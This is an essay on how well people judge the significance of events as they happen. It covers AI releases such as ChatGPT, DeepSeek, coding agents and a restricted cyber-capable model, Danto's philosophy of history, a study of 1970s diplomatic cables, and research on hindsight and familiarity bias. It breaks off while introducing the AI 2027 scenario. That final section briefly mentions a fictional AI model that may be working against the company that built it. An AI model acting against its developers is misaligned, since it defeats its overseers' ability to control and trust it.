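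Demand for Mythos's hacking ability was already known. Criminals and governments were breaking into computers long before AI could help them, and Anthropic put the worldwide cost of cybercrime at roughly $500 billion a year. These attackers were short of people who could find and exploit new flaws, and a model like Mythos could supply that skill. By contrast, spammers had no obvious shortage of text in 2019, and few people knew in 2022 that they wanted a general-purpose chatbot. Anthropic could therefore reasonably forecast what attackers would do with Mythos, but not how much damage they would cause.

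### What developers gain from such announcements

A company that calls its model a turning point is also advertising it. Even a warning that a model is too dangerous to release is an advertisement, because it implies that the model is very capable. Clark recalls that some critics dismissed the GPT-2 announcement as "weird marketing for a trinket". OpenAI had nothing to sell in February 2019, but the announcement ended by saying that it was hiring.

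Anthropic had more at stake in 2026. By September both it and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public, and Axios described them as trying to convince investors that they were growing quickly and governments that their models were safe. The restricted programme gave some of the world's largest technology companies access to Mythos, which they would pay for after using up their free allowance. Anthropic also used the announcement to argue that the United States and its allies must keep a decisive lead in AI, a policy that would benefit an American developer.

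But Anthropic also gave up the chance to sell its best model to everyone in April, and it left competitors several months to catch up. Altman gave up nothing by praising Sora on the day he launched it. A claim deserves more trust if whoever makes it gives something up to do so, and more still if others can test it. The British testers and the maintainers who repaired the flaws had no part in selling Mythos, so their findings are better evidence than Anthropic's announcement.

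### Altman's claim that takeoff has started

On 10 June 2025 Altman published an essay, *The Gentle Singularity*, which begins, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." People in AI usually use "takeoff" to mean a period in which AI speeds up its own development and progress becomes extremely fast. Altman pointed out that researchers were using AI to do AI research faster, and called this a "larval version" of self-improvement. He did not think AI systems were improving themselves independently yet.

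The claim can't yet be judged, partly because Altman did not say what would count against it. He expected daily life to feel manageable throughout, and wrote that exponential progress looks vertical ahead and flat behind, although "it's one smooth curve". If something doubles every year, its growth curve has the same shape wherever one begins to draw it, which makes it difficult to give takeoff a starting date. To show that takeoff started in 2025, one would need evidence that the doubling time became shorter around then, which Altman did not give.

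One of Altman's more specific predictions was that systems able to work out novel insights would probably arrive in 2026, and the cryptographic attacks found with Mythos in July are good examples. They support his forecast of AI's abilities, but AI could have reached this level on schedule without any change of pace in mid-2025. In November 2026, leaders in Silicon Valley said that AI had begun to outpace people's ability to keep up, which is similar to what Altman had described 17 months earlier. If the change really began then, he announced it early.

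### The cryptography statement of December 2026

On 2 December 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of the most sensitive American government systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand future quantum computers. The agency said leading AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some of the cryptography now in use. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) collected the first reactions. Eight large technology companies issued a late-night statement urging everyone to make the same move. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, said he had been briefed and that the discovery was "a big deal". British officials confirmed that the discovery was real but saw no immediate threat.

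Three days later OpenAI and Anthropic explained their part in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026). While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had promptly told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. The weaknesses do not affect the American post-quantum standards. Both companies are moving their systems to post-quantum methods by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned.

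The companies were careful not to cause panic, and CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026) presented their statement as a strong sign that no catastrophe was imminent. Both companies were courting investors and regulators, which gave them good reason to sound reassuring about a discovery of this kind. Critics had seen the opposite incentive in earlier warnings.

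Outsiders can't check how serious the weaknesses are, because the companies named no algorithms and are withholding their methods. The companies are also withholding the exact dates of the discoveries, so nobody else can calculate how long they or the government took to recognise the discoveries' importance. The best evidence of seriousness so far is how informed people acted. The British confirmation came from officials with no product to sell, and replacing a company's cryptography years ahead of schedule is expensive.

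Some of the harm could also begin before any attack succeeds. The NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to read once they are able to, and *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that researchers expect attacks to improve. Messages sent safely this year may become readable later. A published attack on a widely used algorithm would quickly confirm that the discovery mattered. If most organisations switch encryption before such an attack appears, the evidence will have to come from the methods themselves, once the companies consider them safe to release.

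## Whether contemporaries can tell: two million diplomatic cables

Famous cases such as ChatGPT and DeepSeek's V3 cannot show how often people judge importance correctly. That would require a complete record, including forgettable releases and false alarms, which nobody has assembled for AI. A team of historians and social scientists assembled a nearly complete record for American diplomacy in the 1970s, while testing a philosopher's claim that nobody can know at the time what will turn out to matter.

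### Danto's ideal chronicler

In the 1960s, the philosopher Arthur Danto imagined an ideal chronicler who writes down everything as it happens, including what people are thinking, but knows nothing about the future. He argued that even such a complete record would lack much of what historians want to say.

1. Historians often describe an event by referring to a later one. "The Thirty Years War began in 1618" is about something that happened in 1618, but it is true only because the war went on until 1648. Danto called statements like this narrative sentences.
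2. The chronicler cannot write a narrative sentence about an event as it happens, because the later event has not happened yet. In 1618 the chronicler can record that rebels threw officials out of a window in Prague, but not that a thirty-year war has begun.
3. An event's historical significance lies in its connections with later events, and historians need narrative sentences to state those connections.
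4. Complete information about the present therefore does not include the significance of what is happening.

Haddock points out in *Danto's Dialectic* that the chronicle does eventually contain both events, so someone reading it in 1650 could work out which war had begun in 1618. Only the most recent events appear without their consequences, but those are the events that participants have to judge.

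The chronicler can still describe much of what people are doing. Van den Akker's *Knowledge and Narrative* uses an example from Danto. An onlooker can see that a man is planting a rose, even if the rose later dies, but nobody can see that he is planting a prize-winning rose until the judges have awarded the prize. Similarly, anyone at OpenAI on 30 November 2022 could see that the company was releasing a chatbot, but not that it was setting off a race among the largest technology companies.

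Philosophers still disagree about what follows for the past itself. Roth (2012), in *The Pasts*, takes Danto to have shown that truths about a past moment keep accumulating after it is over. Virmajoki (2025), in *Defeating the Ideal Chronicler*, objects that the thought experiment rests on confusing the properties of events with the relations between them. *Philosophy of History Confusing Properties, Relations, Truth, and Knowledge*, a preprint defending Virmajoki against Roth, compares the start of the war to a man who later becomes a father. The birth of his child does not change what he was like beforehand. On either view, nobody in 1618 could have observed a connection with 1648.

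### Prediction without knowledge

Danto's conclusion is about knowledge, and people often predict correctly what they do not strictly know. Haddock finds a gap in Danto's argument. Someone must know what happens after an event to know its significance, but they need not live after it. Astronomers, for example, know the dates of future eclipses. Danto therefore needed a separate argument that nobody can know the relevant parts of the future.

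Danto had two arguments, and Haddock accepts only a weakened version of one. On that version, a belief about the future is not knowledge if somebody could easily make it false. If a historian predicts that a minister will resign in May, but the minister could just as easily resign in April, the historian does not know when the resignation will happen, even if the prediction comes true. ChatGPT's launch was a little like this, since a convincing forecast of its success might have led Nick Turley to choose another date. Haddock concludes that Danto showed limits to foreknowledge but did not prove it impossible.

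How predictable an event is also depends on how one describes it. *What did Danto show?*, a recent paper, quotes the philosopher Louis Mink's observation that we may predict that a famine will cause migration without being able to say how many people will leave, when, or for where. Sam Altman's launch-day remark that language interfaces would be a big deal was a correct prediction of this vaguer kind. People who regarded the storming of the Bastille in 1789 as a legitimate act of popular revolution within days were also right in this general way, though they could hardly have foreseen how it would change ideas of sovereignty in later revolutions.

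The evidence for a prediction also differs from the evidence that later confirms it. Van den Akker's example is Danto's own book, published in 1965. A reader that year might have had good reasons to expect it to become a classic, such as its quality and early reviews, but the evidence that it had become one, including a new edition in 1985, did not exist yet.

*What did Danto show?* is mainly about explanation rather than prediction, but it distinguishes two reasons people may miss an event's significance. Sometimes the significance is unsettled when the event happens. When an animal population splits in two, no biologist can tell whether a new species has begun, because that depends on many later generations. In other cases the facts are already there, but people lack the concept they need to see them. Charles Darwin spent hours examining rocks in a Welsh valley in 1831 and missed the marks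 of glaciers all around him. He recognised them years later, once he knew about glaciation. More research at the time might have helped Darwin, but it can't settle a question whose answer depends on later events.

The paper concludes that Danto's cases have little practical importance, since everybody already knows that explanations of unfinished events have to wait. Waiting is reasonable advice for a historian, but a company director or an official often has to act before the consequences are clear, and needs to know how good a prediction can be.

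### Two million cables

Risi, Sharma and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting history*, tried to measure whether contemporaries can judge an event's importance. In their ideal study, experts would list every event as it happened, however trivial, and rate its importance by fixed rules. Decades later, other experts would rate the same events by the same rules. That would take a lifetime, so the team looked for existing documents that could approximate these ratings.

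The test used 1,952,029 cables that the US State Department and its embassies exchanged between 1973, when the department began storing cables electronically, and 1979. Cables were the main way of sending important information between Washington and its diplomats. Most concerned routine business such as travel schedules and embassy parties, which made the collection suitable.

The researchers used the markings on each cable to estimate how important diplomats thought it was at the time. Two historians who knew the period read hundreds of cables, picked out 22 markings and gave each a positive or negative weight. A cable's score was the sum of its weights. The markings that raised the score included "Cherokee", which meant that the president or the secretary of state should see the cable, "flash", which meant that it was very urgent, and a secret classification. A label for administrative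 business lowered the score.

For the later judgement, the researchers used *Foreign Relations of the United States*, a series in which State Department historians publish selected documents decades after the events. The historians had chosen 1,723 of the cables, or 0.09%.

The researchers also built a rough substitute for the ideal chronicler. They trained a machine-learning model on the cables from 1973 to 1978 and the historians' choices from those years, then used it to predict the choices for 1979. The model was a large set of decision trees, with each new tree correcting errors left by the earlier ones. Its inputs were the markings, thousands of other labels, and the text, which a separate program had reduced to 500 topics, each a group of words that tend to occur together. The model could learn which subjects historians had valued in the past, but it had no information about events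 after a cable was sent.

### What the 1979 cables showed

A judge who flags cables as historic can make two kinds of error. A false alarm is a flagged cable that the historians did not select, and a miss is a selected cable that the judge did not flag. Precision is the share of flagged cables that the historians selected. Recall is the share of selected cables that the judge flagged.

precision = hits ÷ (hits + false alarms)

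recall = hits ÷ (hits + misses)

It is easy to maximise precision or recall alone. Flagging every cable gives perfect recall, and flagging only the safest one may give perfect precision. Researchers therefore often combine the two in a figure called F1, which is twice their product divided by their sum. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is low if either is low.

The department's 1979 cables numbered 321,654, and the historians had selected 168.

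| | Markings at the time | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 17 | 27 |
| False alarms | 753 | 173 |
| Misses | 151 | 141 |
| Correctly left unflagged | 320,733 | 321,313 |
| Precision | 2.2% | 13.5% |
| Recall | 10.1% | 16.1% |
| F1 | 0.036 | 0.147 |

About 98% of the cables that stood out by their markings were not selected for the volumes, and the markings missed nine of every ten cables that were. The model produced fewer than a quarter as many false alarms and found ten more of the selected cables, but it still missed 141 of 168. Scientific American's *Automating History's First Draft* (2019) gives 0.05 for the markings instead of 0.036 because its figure covers all seven years.

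These results are better than they look, because only about one in 1,900 cables from 1979 was selected. A random sample of 770 would include 0.4 selected cables on average. The 770 marked cables included 17, a precision about 42 times the base rate of 0.052%. One of the study's most quoted results is that, across all seven years, the highest-scoring cables were four percentage points more likely to be selected than the lowest-scoring ones. Scientific American presents this as a weak relationship, but four percentage points is a large difference when the average chance of selection is 0.09%.

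The diplomats' markings thus did help identify historic cables, but such cables were so rare that most of the marked ones weren't historic. Risi and colleagues showed the effect of this rarity by reducing the number of unselected cables. With one unselected cable for each selected one, the markings reached an F1 of 0.86. With 50 for each it was 0.33, and with 100 it was 0.24. In 1979, the markings flagged 10% of selected cables and 0.23% of the others. At those rates, 98% of the flags would be right if there were equal numbers of both, and 30% would be right with 100 unselected cables for each selected one. The actual ratio was over 1,900 to one, and only 2% of the flags were right.

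The model and the markings mostly found different cables. Only three of the 17 cables the markings found were also among the model's 27, so together they found 41 of the 168, or 24%. The model ranked highly a cable titled "Passing the Torch: Saddam Is Solidly In Charge", which its sender had marked as neither urgent nor restricted. It ranked a cable about the department's refusal to hire gay people almost last among those the historians chose. That cable was unclassified and administrative, and no other selected cable from those seven years was like it, so the model had no similar example to learn from. Historians of foreign policy came to care about the subject later than campaigners, who already cared about it in the 1970s.

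The model can also trade precision for recall. When the researchers tuned it to help archivists, it discarded 96% of cables and kept 80% of those the historians had selected, according to Scientific American. At those rates, about 12,900 of the 1979 cables would be left to read, including about 134 the historians had selected. That would be much more useful to an archivist who has several months to read them than to a secretary of state.

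### Cables, events and historians

Judging contemporaries by individual cables rather than by events probably makes them look worse than they were. Of the ten cables with the highest importance scores, eight concerned matters such as the Iranian Revolution, the second arms-limitation treaty with the Soviet Union and Vietnam's invasion of Cambodia. A diplomat who marked a report on the Iranian Revolution as urgent judged the event correctly, even if the historians later printed somebody else's report or a White House memorandum.

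Risi and colleagues read all 200 of the model's picks to check for this problem, and found that 83 of the 173 false alarms were on the same subjects as the hits. Counting those as correct would raise the model's precision from 13.5% to 55%, and its F1 to about 0.25. However, an automatic search for false alarms whose text resembled a selected cable hardly changed the precision, so the improvement depends on how broadly a reader defines a subject. They did not give a similar count for the markings' 753 false alarms. Some of those would surely count as correct too, so the true figure for contemporary judgement may be well above 2%.

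The historians' choices are also an imperfect standard. The law requires the volumes to be a thorough, accurate and reliable record of major foreign policy decisions and significant diplomatic activity, according to the Office of the Historian's *About the Series*. An event abroad could matter a great deal without leading to an American decision. Emily Erikson, a sociologist not involved in the study, welcomed the test but told Scientific American that inclusion was up to the subjective judgement of a few historians.

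Those historians had not finished publishing their volumes on 1979 when the journal accepted the study in April 2019. The Office of the Historian's *Status of the Foreign Relations of the United States Series* dates the volume on South Asia to August 2019 and the one on the Iran hostage crisis, which began in November 1979, to November 2020. The office's *Press Release* (2024) dates the volume on national security policy to March 2024, and its *About the Digital Edition* dates the first chapters on Western Europe to August 2025. Some of the false alarms from 1979 would therefore probably count as hits now.

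The historians had selected about 0.095% of the cables from 1973 to 1978 but only 0.052% of those from 1979. If they eventually select the same share from 1979, they will add about 140 cables. If the markings pick out a tenth of those, as they did before, the markings' precision would rise from 2% to about 4%. It could rise further, since a hostage crisis is the kind of event that diplomats mark as urgent.

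Other features of the study could make contemporaries look more perceptive than they were. The historians who compiled the volumes could not read two million cables, and they may have started with the ones marked for the president. If so, some of the agreement between diplomats and historians came from the markings rather than foresight. The researchers also chose the cutoff score for counting a cable as flagged by finding the one that gave the best F1, which a diplomat in 1979 could not have done. They chose the model's cutoff the same way, so this does not explain its lead.

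The markings are also only a proxy for what diplomats believed. Nearly all of the 25 highest-scoring false alarms were secret, and many carried the Cherokee or flash designation. The top two reported sensitive contacts with foreign leaders. A diplomat may classify a cable to protect a source and mark it urgent because it needs a reply by morning, without expecting anybody to remember it in 30 years. Matthew Connelly, the historian on the research team, attributes the false alarms to "a kind of narcissism of the present". That may describe people who call ordinary events historic, but it is unfair to a diplomat who was only protecting a source.

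On balance, Risi and colleagues judged Danto to be "substantively correct". Their test could not have refuted him, since even a model that picked every selected cable would only have predicted the cables' significance, not known it. Poor results could not prove him right either, because a better model might do better. The study is stronger evidence for the practical conclusion that people can detect importance at the time far better than chance and still be wrong about most of the events they single out.

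A modern language model would capture the meaning of the cables much better than a program that sorted their words into 500 topics, so it might improve on the 2019 results. But its training data would also cover the Iran–Iraq War and the invasion of Kuwait, so it could pick out the cable about Saddam Hussein using hindsight. A fair test would require a model trained only on text written before 1980.

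### From embassies to AI companies

Rarity lowers precision as a matter of arithmetic, so the effect applies to AI too. Suppose an expert follows 5,000 new models, papers and tools in a year, five of which are turning points. The expert recognises four of the five and mistakes only 1% of the rest for turning points. That makes four correct announcements and about 50 false alarms, a precision of about 7%. Colleagues would probably regard the expert as an enthusiast whose announcements they could ignore, even though the expert's judgement is excellent.

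The 2% figure does not apply directly to AI, where few people have to sort through a pile as large as the State Department's. A director who considers ten major launches a year, one of which matters, has a task more like the study's smaller piles, in which contemporary markings did much better. But whoever decides which launches reach the director does face a long list. OpenAI's executives did not bring ChatGPT to their whole board, and Anthropic announced Claude Code as the second item in a post about a model. The cable about hiring gay people was passed over in a similar way, since its administrative label marked it as something busy readers could skip.

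Diplomats also marked each cable only once, when they sent it. People involved in AI can change their minds as evidence arrives, as Turley did within days of ChatGPT's launch and Simon Willison did within weeks of trying the new coding models. The cable study measures first impressions and doesn't estimate how long recognition takes, so its results are more relevant to decisions that people must make on the day, such as whether to release a model, than to those that can wait a month.

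The historians' standard also differs from the one used here for turning points. They chose documents that give a good account of American policy, and a cable can do that without having changed anything. They had decades to see what followed, whereas the oldest of the AI cases, GPT-2, is less than eight years old, and people have had only a year to judge the coding agents. By 2050, some events that now look like turning points may seem minor, and historians may have found others in releases that nobody now remembers.

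The researchers improved on human judgement in diplomacy with a model trained on 1,555 cables from before 1979 that historians had selected. Doing the same in AI would be hard, because AI has perhaps a dozen events that most people would agree were turning points, and they differ from one another much more than diplomatic cables do.

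## What the cases share and where they differ

OpenAI's staff understood what ChatGPT could do but misjudged how many people would want it. Simon Willison, by contrast, needed six weeks to appreciate the ability of a model he was already using. The table compares these judgements with seven others whose results are reasonably clear. It omits Altman's claim that takeoff has started and the cryptography announcement of December 2026 because nobody can assess them yet.

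| Who judged, and which event | What they judged | Outcome | Lag | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's ChatGPT team, on ChatGPT | Use | Missed | 1 to 4 days | User figures |
| Greg Brockman, on ChatGPT and GPT-4 | Others' reaction | Misplaced expectation | Unclear | ChatGPT's success |
| Google, on chatbots | Others' reaction | Misplaced expectation | At most 8 weeks | ChatGPT's success |
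| Investors, on DeepSeek | Cost | Missed, then misplaced expectation | 32 days from V3, 7 from R1 | Probably headlines and the app's ranking |
| Ben Thompson, on DeepSeek's R1 | Others' reaction | Missed | 7 days | Public alarm |
| Willison, on Claude Opus 4.5 | Capability | Missed at first | 41 days | Long jobs over the holidays |
| OpenAI, on GPT-2 | Use by wrongdoers | False alarm | – | Nine months with little misuse |
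| Altman, on Sora | Use | False alarm | – | OpenAI closed the app |
| Anthropic, on Claude Mythos | Capability | Recognised in time | None | Tests before the announcement |

A false alarm has no recognition lag, so for GPT-2 and Sora the last column gives what showed the announcement to be wrong.

Six of the nine judgements were about use or other people's reactions, and all six were wrong. Some were too low, as with ChatGPT, and others too high, as with Sora. Nine well-known cases can't show how often such judgements fail in general. The ChatGPT case is more informative because the people who built it were roughly right about its ability and wrong about its users in the same week. They can't have misjudged its users simply because they didn't know the product.

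People recognized the turning points soonest when they could watch a number change. OpenAI's team had a count of users from the first day, whereas Willison had to judge from his own work. Investors also had a number, DeepSeek's training cost, but they could not infer from it how other investors would react.

### Insiders grow used to their own systems

Sandhini Agarwal said OpenAI was surprised because people who work on models all day forget how surprising the models are. Researchers have tested two versions of this idea. People may assume that others know what they know, or that others feel as little as they do.

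Economists call the first of these errors the curse of knowledge. Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber (1989), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings*, gave 51 business students reports on eight real companies and asked them to predict each company's earnings per share for 1980. Two months later, other students read the same reports with the actual 1980 earnings filled in. They had to guess the first group's average prediction, so they should have ignored the extra figure. Instead, their guesses tended to fall between the prediction and the actual earnings:

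guess = *w* × actual earnings + (1 − *w*) × first group's prediction

A *w* of 0 means the informed students have put their knowledge aside completely, and a *w* of 1 means they are behaving as if everybody had known the answer. For example, if the first group predicted $3.00 and the company earned $4.00, a guess of $3.40 gives a *w* of 0.4.

The report on the company Diamond Shamrock suggests how a detail can seem more important in hindsight than it did at the time. It mentioned that an acquisition had reduced 1979 earnings by about 30 cents a share, and that the effect should be smaller in 1980. Earnings then rose from $3.37 a share to $3.66. Anyone who knows about the rise will see the 30 cents as the explanation and may assume that the first readers did too, although to them it was one detail among many.

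Nineteen students made their guesses for money, and another 13 also learned the right answer after each guess. The feedback did not help, although a modest improvement could go undetected in groups this small. The bias fell by about half when students traded assets whose value depended on the first group's prediction, partly because the less biased students traded somewhat more often. At OpenAI, the employee who suggested a million users was outnumbered on Slack and had no such market in which to make money from the doubters.

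The second error is closer to what Agarwal described. *Changing Places*, by Van Boven and colleagues, summarises an experiment in which people copied out a mildly funny joke either once or five times. Those who copied it five times found it less funny and expected it to amuse other people less on first hearing. Duke University's *Experience Doesn't Always Make You an Expert* (2014) adds that they were less inclined to share it. In another experiment, one group repeatedly saw a photograph of Lady Gaga in a leather outfit, and a second group repeatedly saw one of her dressed only in crime scene tape. Each group thought the photograph it had seen less often would shock a newcomer more. Since the two groups disagreed, the pictures alone can't explain the result.

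These experiments lasted minutes, while OpenAI's staff had worked with their models for months. The experiments make Agarwal's explanation plausible, but they can't show that familiarity accounts for an error of ten times or more.

Familiarity also doesn't explain OpenAI's reaction to GPT-2. The company's researchers knew the model better than anyone, and it alarmed them more than it alarmed most outsiders. The curse of knowledge, the tendency to assume that others know what you know, may still apply, because by Jack Clark's account OpenAI had imagined wrongdoers as skilled as its own researchers. That tendency can lead people both to underestimate how much a chatbot will surprise the public and to overestimate how competent spammers are.

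### Popularity feeds on itself

A company that avoided both errors might still fail to predict a hit. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) tested this by letting the same songs compete several times. They set up a website where 14,341 visitors, mostly American teenagers and young adults, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them, and download any they liked.

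A fifth of the visitors saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers used their downloads to measure each song's appeal. Everyone else was assigned at random to one of eight "worlds". People in a world could also see how many times earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song, but they knew nothing about the other seven. Every song began with no downloads. The experiment ran twice, with about 700 people in each world each time.

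In all eight worlds, a few songs took a larger share of the downloads than they did among people who chose independently. A song's share also differed more from one world to another than it did between random halves of the independent group. In the second run, the researchers listed songs in order of popularity instead of scattering them over the screen, and both effects grew. The two runs are not perfectly comparable, because women made up 36% of visitors in the first and 74% in the second, but the comparisons within each run are sound.

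Quality still mattered, since the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. When the researchers measured success by share of downloads, the best songs were also the hardest to predict, because they could do fairly well or extremely well.

Small accidents could have large effects because each song had few downloads. In the first run, songs averaged only about 17 downloads per world, according to Salganik and colleagues' figures. At least half the visitors listened to no more than one song, so a few early downloads could decide which song a newcomer tried.

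In *Leading the Herd Astray*, a follow-up with 12,207 people, the experimenters inverted the songs' true popularity. The false popularity became real over time for most songs, but not for the market as a whole.

OpenAI's trial with friends and relatives resembled the group in the music experiment that saw no download counts. In an interview that Willison (2025) quotes, John Schulman said he had expected ChatGPT to be intuitive and to gain a following, but not to reach "this level of mainstream popularity". The music experiment suggests that nobody could have predicted much more than that. Nobody can rerun November 2022, so it is impossible to say whether ChatGPT would have reached a million users in five days in most reruns or only in a few.

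Sora doesn't fit this pattern well. It spread about as fast as ChatGPT at first, yet OpenAI shut it down within six months. Imitation can lead many people to try a product at once, but they may not keep using it.

### A smooth trend crosses a threshold

Imitation also does little to explain why programmers started relying on coding agents, since they heard plenty of praise for new models in November 2025 and mostly discounted it. They changed their habits after the agents finished long jobs for them. Because errors compound over many steps, a modest gain in reliability can make such jobs worth delegating, even though benchmarks show nothing unusual.

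The threshold differs between programmers. Someone with short tasks and thorough automatic tests can trust an agent months before someone who maintains old software without tests. If these thresholds were spread evenly, the profession would change gradually even though each programmer changed suddenly. For many programmers to share the impression of a jump, something therefore has to make them change at about the same time. In this case the Christmas break probably did, by giving many of them time to experiment in the same fortnight.

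This explanation is suspiciously easy to apply afterwards, because one can place a threshold on any rising curve at the point where people changed their behaviour. In a real test, programmers would write down in advance how reliable an agent must be before they would give it a particular job, then check whether they handed the job over at that level. The existing evidence is mostly testimony, though it comes from several people who had no wish to promote the tools.

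ChatGPT is hard to explain this way because its raw abilities were barely new. Conversational training may have made it convenient enough for people who don't write software, but this remains a guess because nobody was measuring convenience.

### People act once they know that others have noticed

People sometimes act on a fact only once they know others have noticed it. Investors probably treated DeepSeek's cost figure this way, since it had been public for 32 days when Nvidia's shares fell.

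Visitors learned from a high download count that a song might be worth hearing, whereas an investor might have formed a correct opinion of DeepSeek in December and still have waited for others to reach the same one.

The effect should be strongest where the reward for acting depends on what other people do. It was probably weak for Willison, since a good coding agent saves its user time whether or not anyone else has one. But Max Woolf felt he couldn't praise the new coding models as they deserved without sounding like a promoter. Such praise is less risky to a programmer's reputation after several respected programmers have offered it, and by February 2026 they had. So some of the apparent delay among programmers may have been reluctance to speak.

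The evidence for this mechanism is weaker than the evidence for imitation because it depends largely on the timing of a one-day fall in share prices. The mechanism also does not describe Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos, which the company made before outsiders had any opinion of the model, based on flaws it could count itself.

### Hindsight bias

Most of the evidence for these mechanisms comes from people who already knew how things had turned out. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured how knowing an outcome changes people's judgement.

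Students read a passage of about 150 words on a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, then estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. One group of 20 students received only the passage. Fischhoff told each of four other groups of 20 that a different outcome had happened, so at least three of the groups had false information.

| Outcome | Estimate by students told no outcome | Estimate by students told that this one happened |
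|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

The right-hand column adds up to 171% because each group rated the ending it was given as likely. Fischhoff repeated the test with other events and other students, making 24 comparisons. The estimate rose every time, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

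The ending also changed which facts seemed important. The passage mentioned that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students who believed the British had won rated this fact's relevance at 5.8 on a seven-point scale, while those who believed the Gurkhas had won rated it at 4.1. Similarly, the ChatGPT team saw the product's daily testers as a sign of staying power only after it had succeeded.

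In a second experiment, Fischhoff told students an outcome and asked them to answer as they would have without knowing it. Their estimates for that outcome were still 9.2 points higher than those of students who did not know it. In a third, students guessed how uninformed students elsewhere had answered, and they overshot by 8.7 points. The third result is the most relevant to judging Google or the investors of January 2025, because it concerns what other people could have foreseen.

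People misremember real predictions too. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, people estimated the chances of various events, such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, they tried to recall their estimates. They remembered their estimates as higher than they had been for events they believed had happened, and lower for events they believed had not.

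Camerer and colleagues regard this as the same error as the curse of knowledge, except that people misjudge what they themselves used to know instead of what a less informed stranger knows.

Attempts to repeat the 1975 experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online catalogue of replications, lists one success and two failures. The success, from 2021, had 890 participants and found a fairly large average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, tested 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference. Their pooled effect across all comparisons was only 0.12. The other failure, from 2024, may not be independent of theirs, since both studies also covered symptoms of depression and describe their results in similar words.

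The size of the effect in short written stories is therefore uncertain. In *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff cites a much larger body of work that found the bias in medicine, law and other practical settings. He founded the field he is reviewing, but all of that work is unlikely to be mistaken. He also reports that warning people about the bias has no discernible effect, and that helping them reconstruct their earlier perspective might do more.

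Hindsight bias tends to make people remember having expected what happened. Altman's recollections shifted slightly in this direction, and by 2025 he remembered being more confident in ChatGPT than he had described in January 2023. Most of his colleagues instead say that ChatGPT amazed them. Because hindsight bias tends to erase memories of surprise, their accounts of being surprised are more believable.

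### Which stories people retell

Accurate memories can still mislead if people repeat only some of them. The best-known story about OpenAI's forecasts is the betting pool, which Willison and many others have quoted. But the employee who suggested a million users on Slack was almost exactly right about the first five days. The guess became public two years after the launch, without a name attached, and it contradicts the story that nobody at OpenAI expected the success.

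Correct predictions that a product will flop get little attention, because they give nobody a reason to write an article. Liam Fedus doubted ChatGPT partly because earlier general-purpose chatbots had failed. The same reasoning would have correctly predicted the failures of Meta's BlenderBot and Galactica, but it became newsworthy only when it was wrong about ChatGPT.

Founders also have reasons to like a story of accidental success. It implies that the product was good enough to need no marketing, and it lets them boast while sounding modest. OpenAI's employees turned "low-key research preview" into a joke and printed it on laptop stickers, and Brockman used the phrase again on ChatGPT's first anniversary, as Business Insider reported. On the third anniversary, Willison recalled a Forbes report that OpenAI had shelved the chatbot before changing its mind, which makes it look even more as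 if the success almost didn't happen.

The story of surprise can also serve as an excuse. If nobody could have expected a hit, it is easier to forgive OpenAI for a login system that couldn't handle the demand and for letting directors learn of the launch from Twitter. The surprise may still have been real, but companies probably tell such stories more readily than stories in which executives confidently predicted a success and the product failed.

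Journalists and bloggers also affect which cases are recorded, because an expert who was proved wrong makes a better story than one who correctly dismissed a minor release. If an executive dismisses 500 releases as minor and two of them turn out to be turning points, the executive was right 99.6% of the time but will be known for the two mistakes. That success rate isn't evidence of good judgement either, because someone who dismissed every release without looking would have done just as well.

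### What a fair sample would need

To find out how well participants judge importance, researchers would need forecasts recorded before every major release. They would have to choose the releases by a fixed rule, such as every new model or product from the ten largest developers, so that nobody could add one because it later became famous. Risi and colleagues avoided this selection problem in their work on diplomatic cables because the archive also kept the unimportant ones.

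The forecasts would have to be specific enough to score, such as a probability that a product will have a million users within a week, rather than "This will be big." Each person should forecast ability, use and other people's reactions separately, because the ChatGPT team's errors were spread so unevenly across the three. The researchers would need to keep the forecasts sealed until the results were in, or a confident prediction from a company's president might influence everyone else's. Dated revisions would then show the recognition lag without relying on anyone's memory of when they changed their mind.

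A study of how well people recognise AI turning points could estimate the rate of false alarms much sooner than the rate of misses. If one release in 50 is a turning point, 200 releases will include about four. A group that recognises two of those four might have a true success rate anywhere between about 7% and 93%, at 95% confidence. To estimate that rate to within ten percentage points, researchers would need about 100 turning points, and therefore around 5,000 releases. But the original 200 releases would include about 196 that were not turning points, enough to estimate the false alarm rate fairly well.

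## What AI scenarios assume their characters know

Nobody has collected the forecasts that would show how often people recognise AI turning points, so writers of scenarios about advanced AI have to assume whether their characters will. In the best-known recent scenario, officials and executives understand that they face a momentous choice and meet to make it. Other writers treat the failure to recognise such a choice as a danger in itself, or describe changes so gradual that nobody faces one.

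### Who learns what in AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company racing a Chinese rival called DeepCent. OpenBrain uses each of its models to help build the next, and by September 2027 its methods are improving about 50 times as fast as people alone could improve them. The story splits in October, when a committee decides whether to keep using a model that may be working against the company.

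Until then, knowledge spreads outwards in stages. The table follows it through the web edition, AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*.

| Month in 2027 | Who learns | What they learn | How |
|---|---|---|---|
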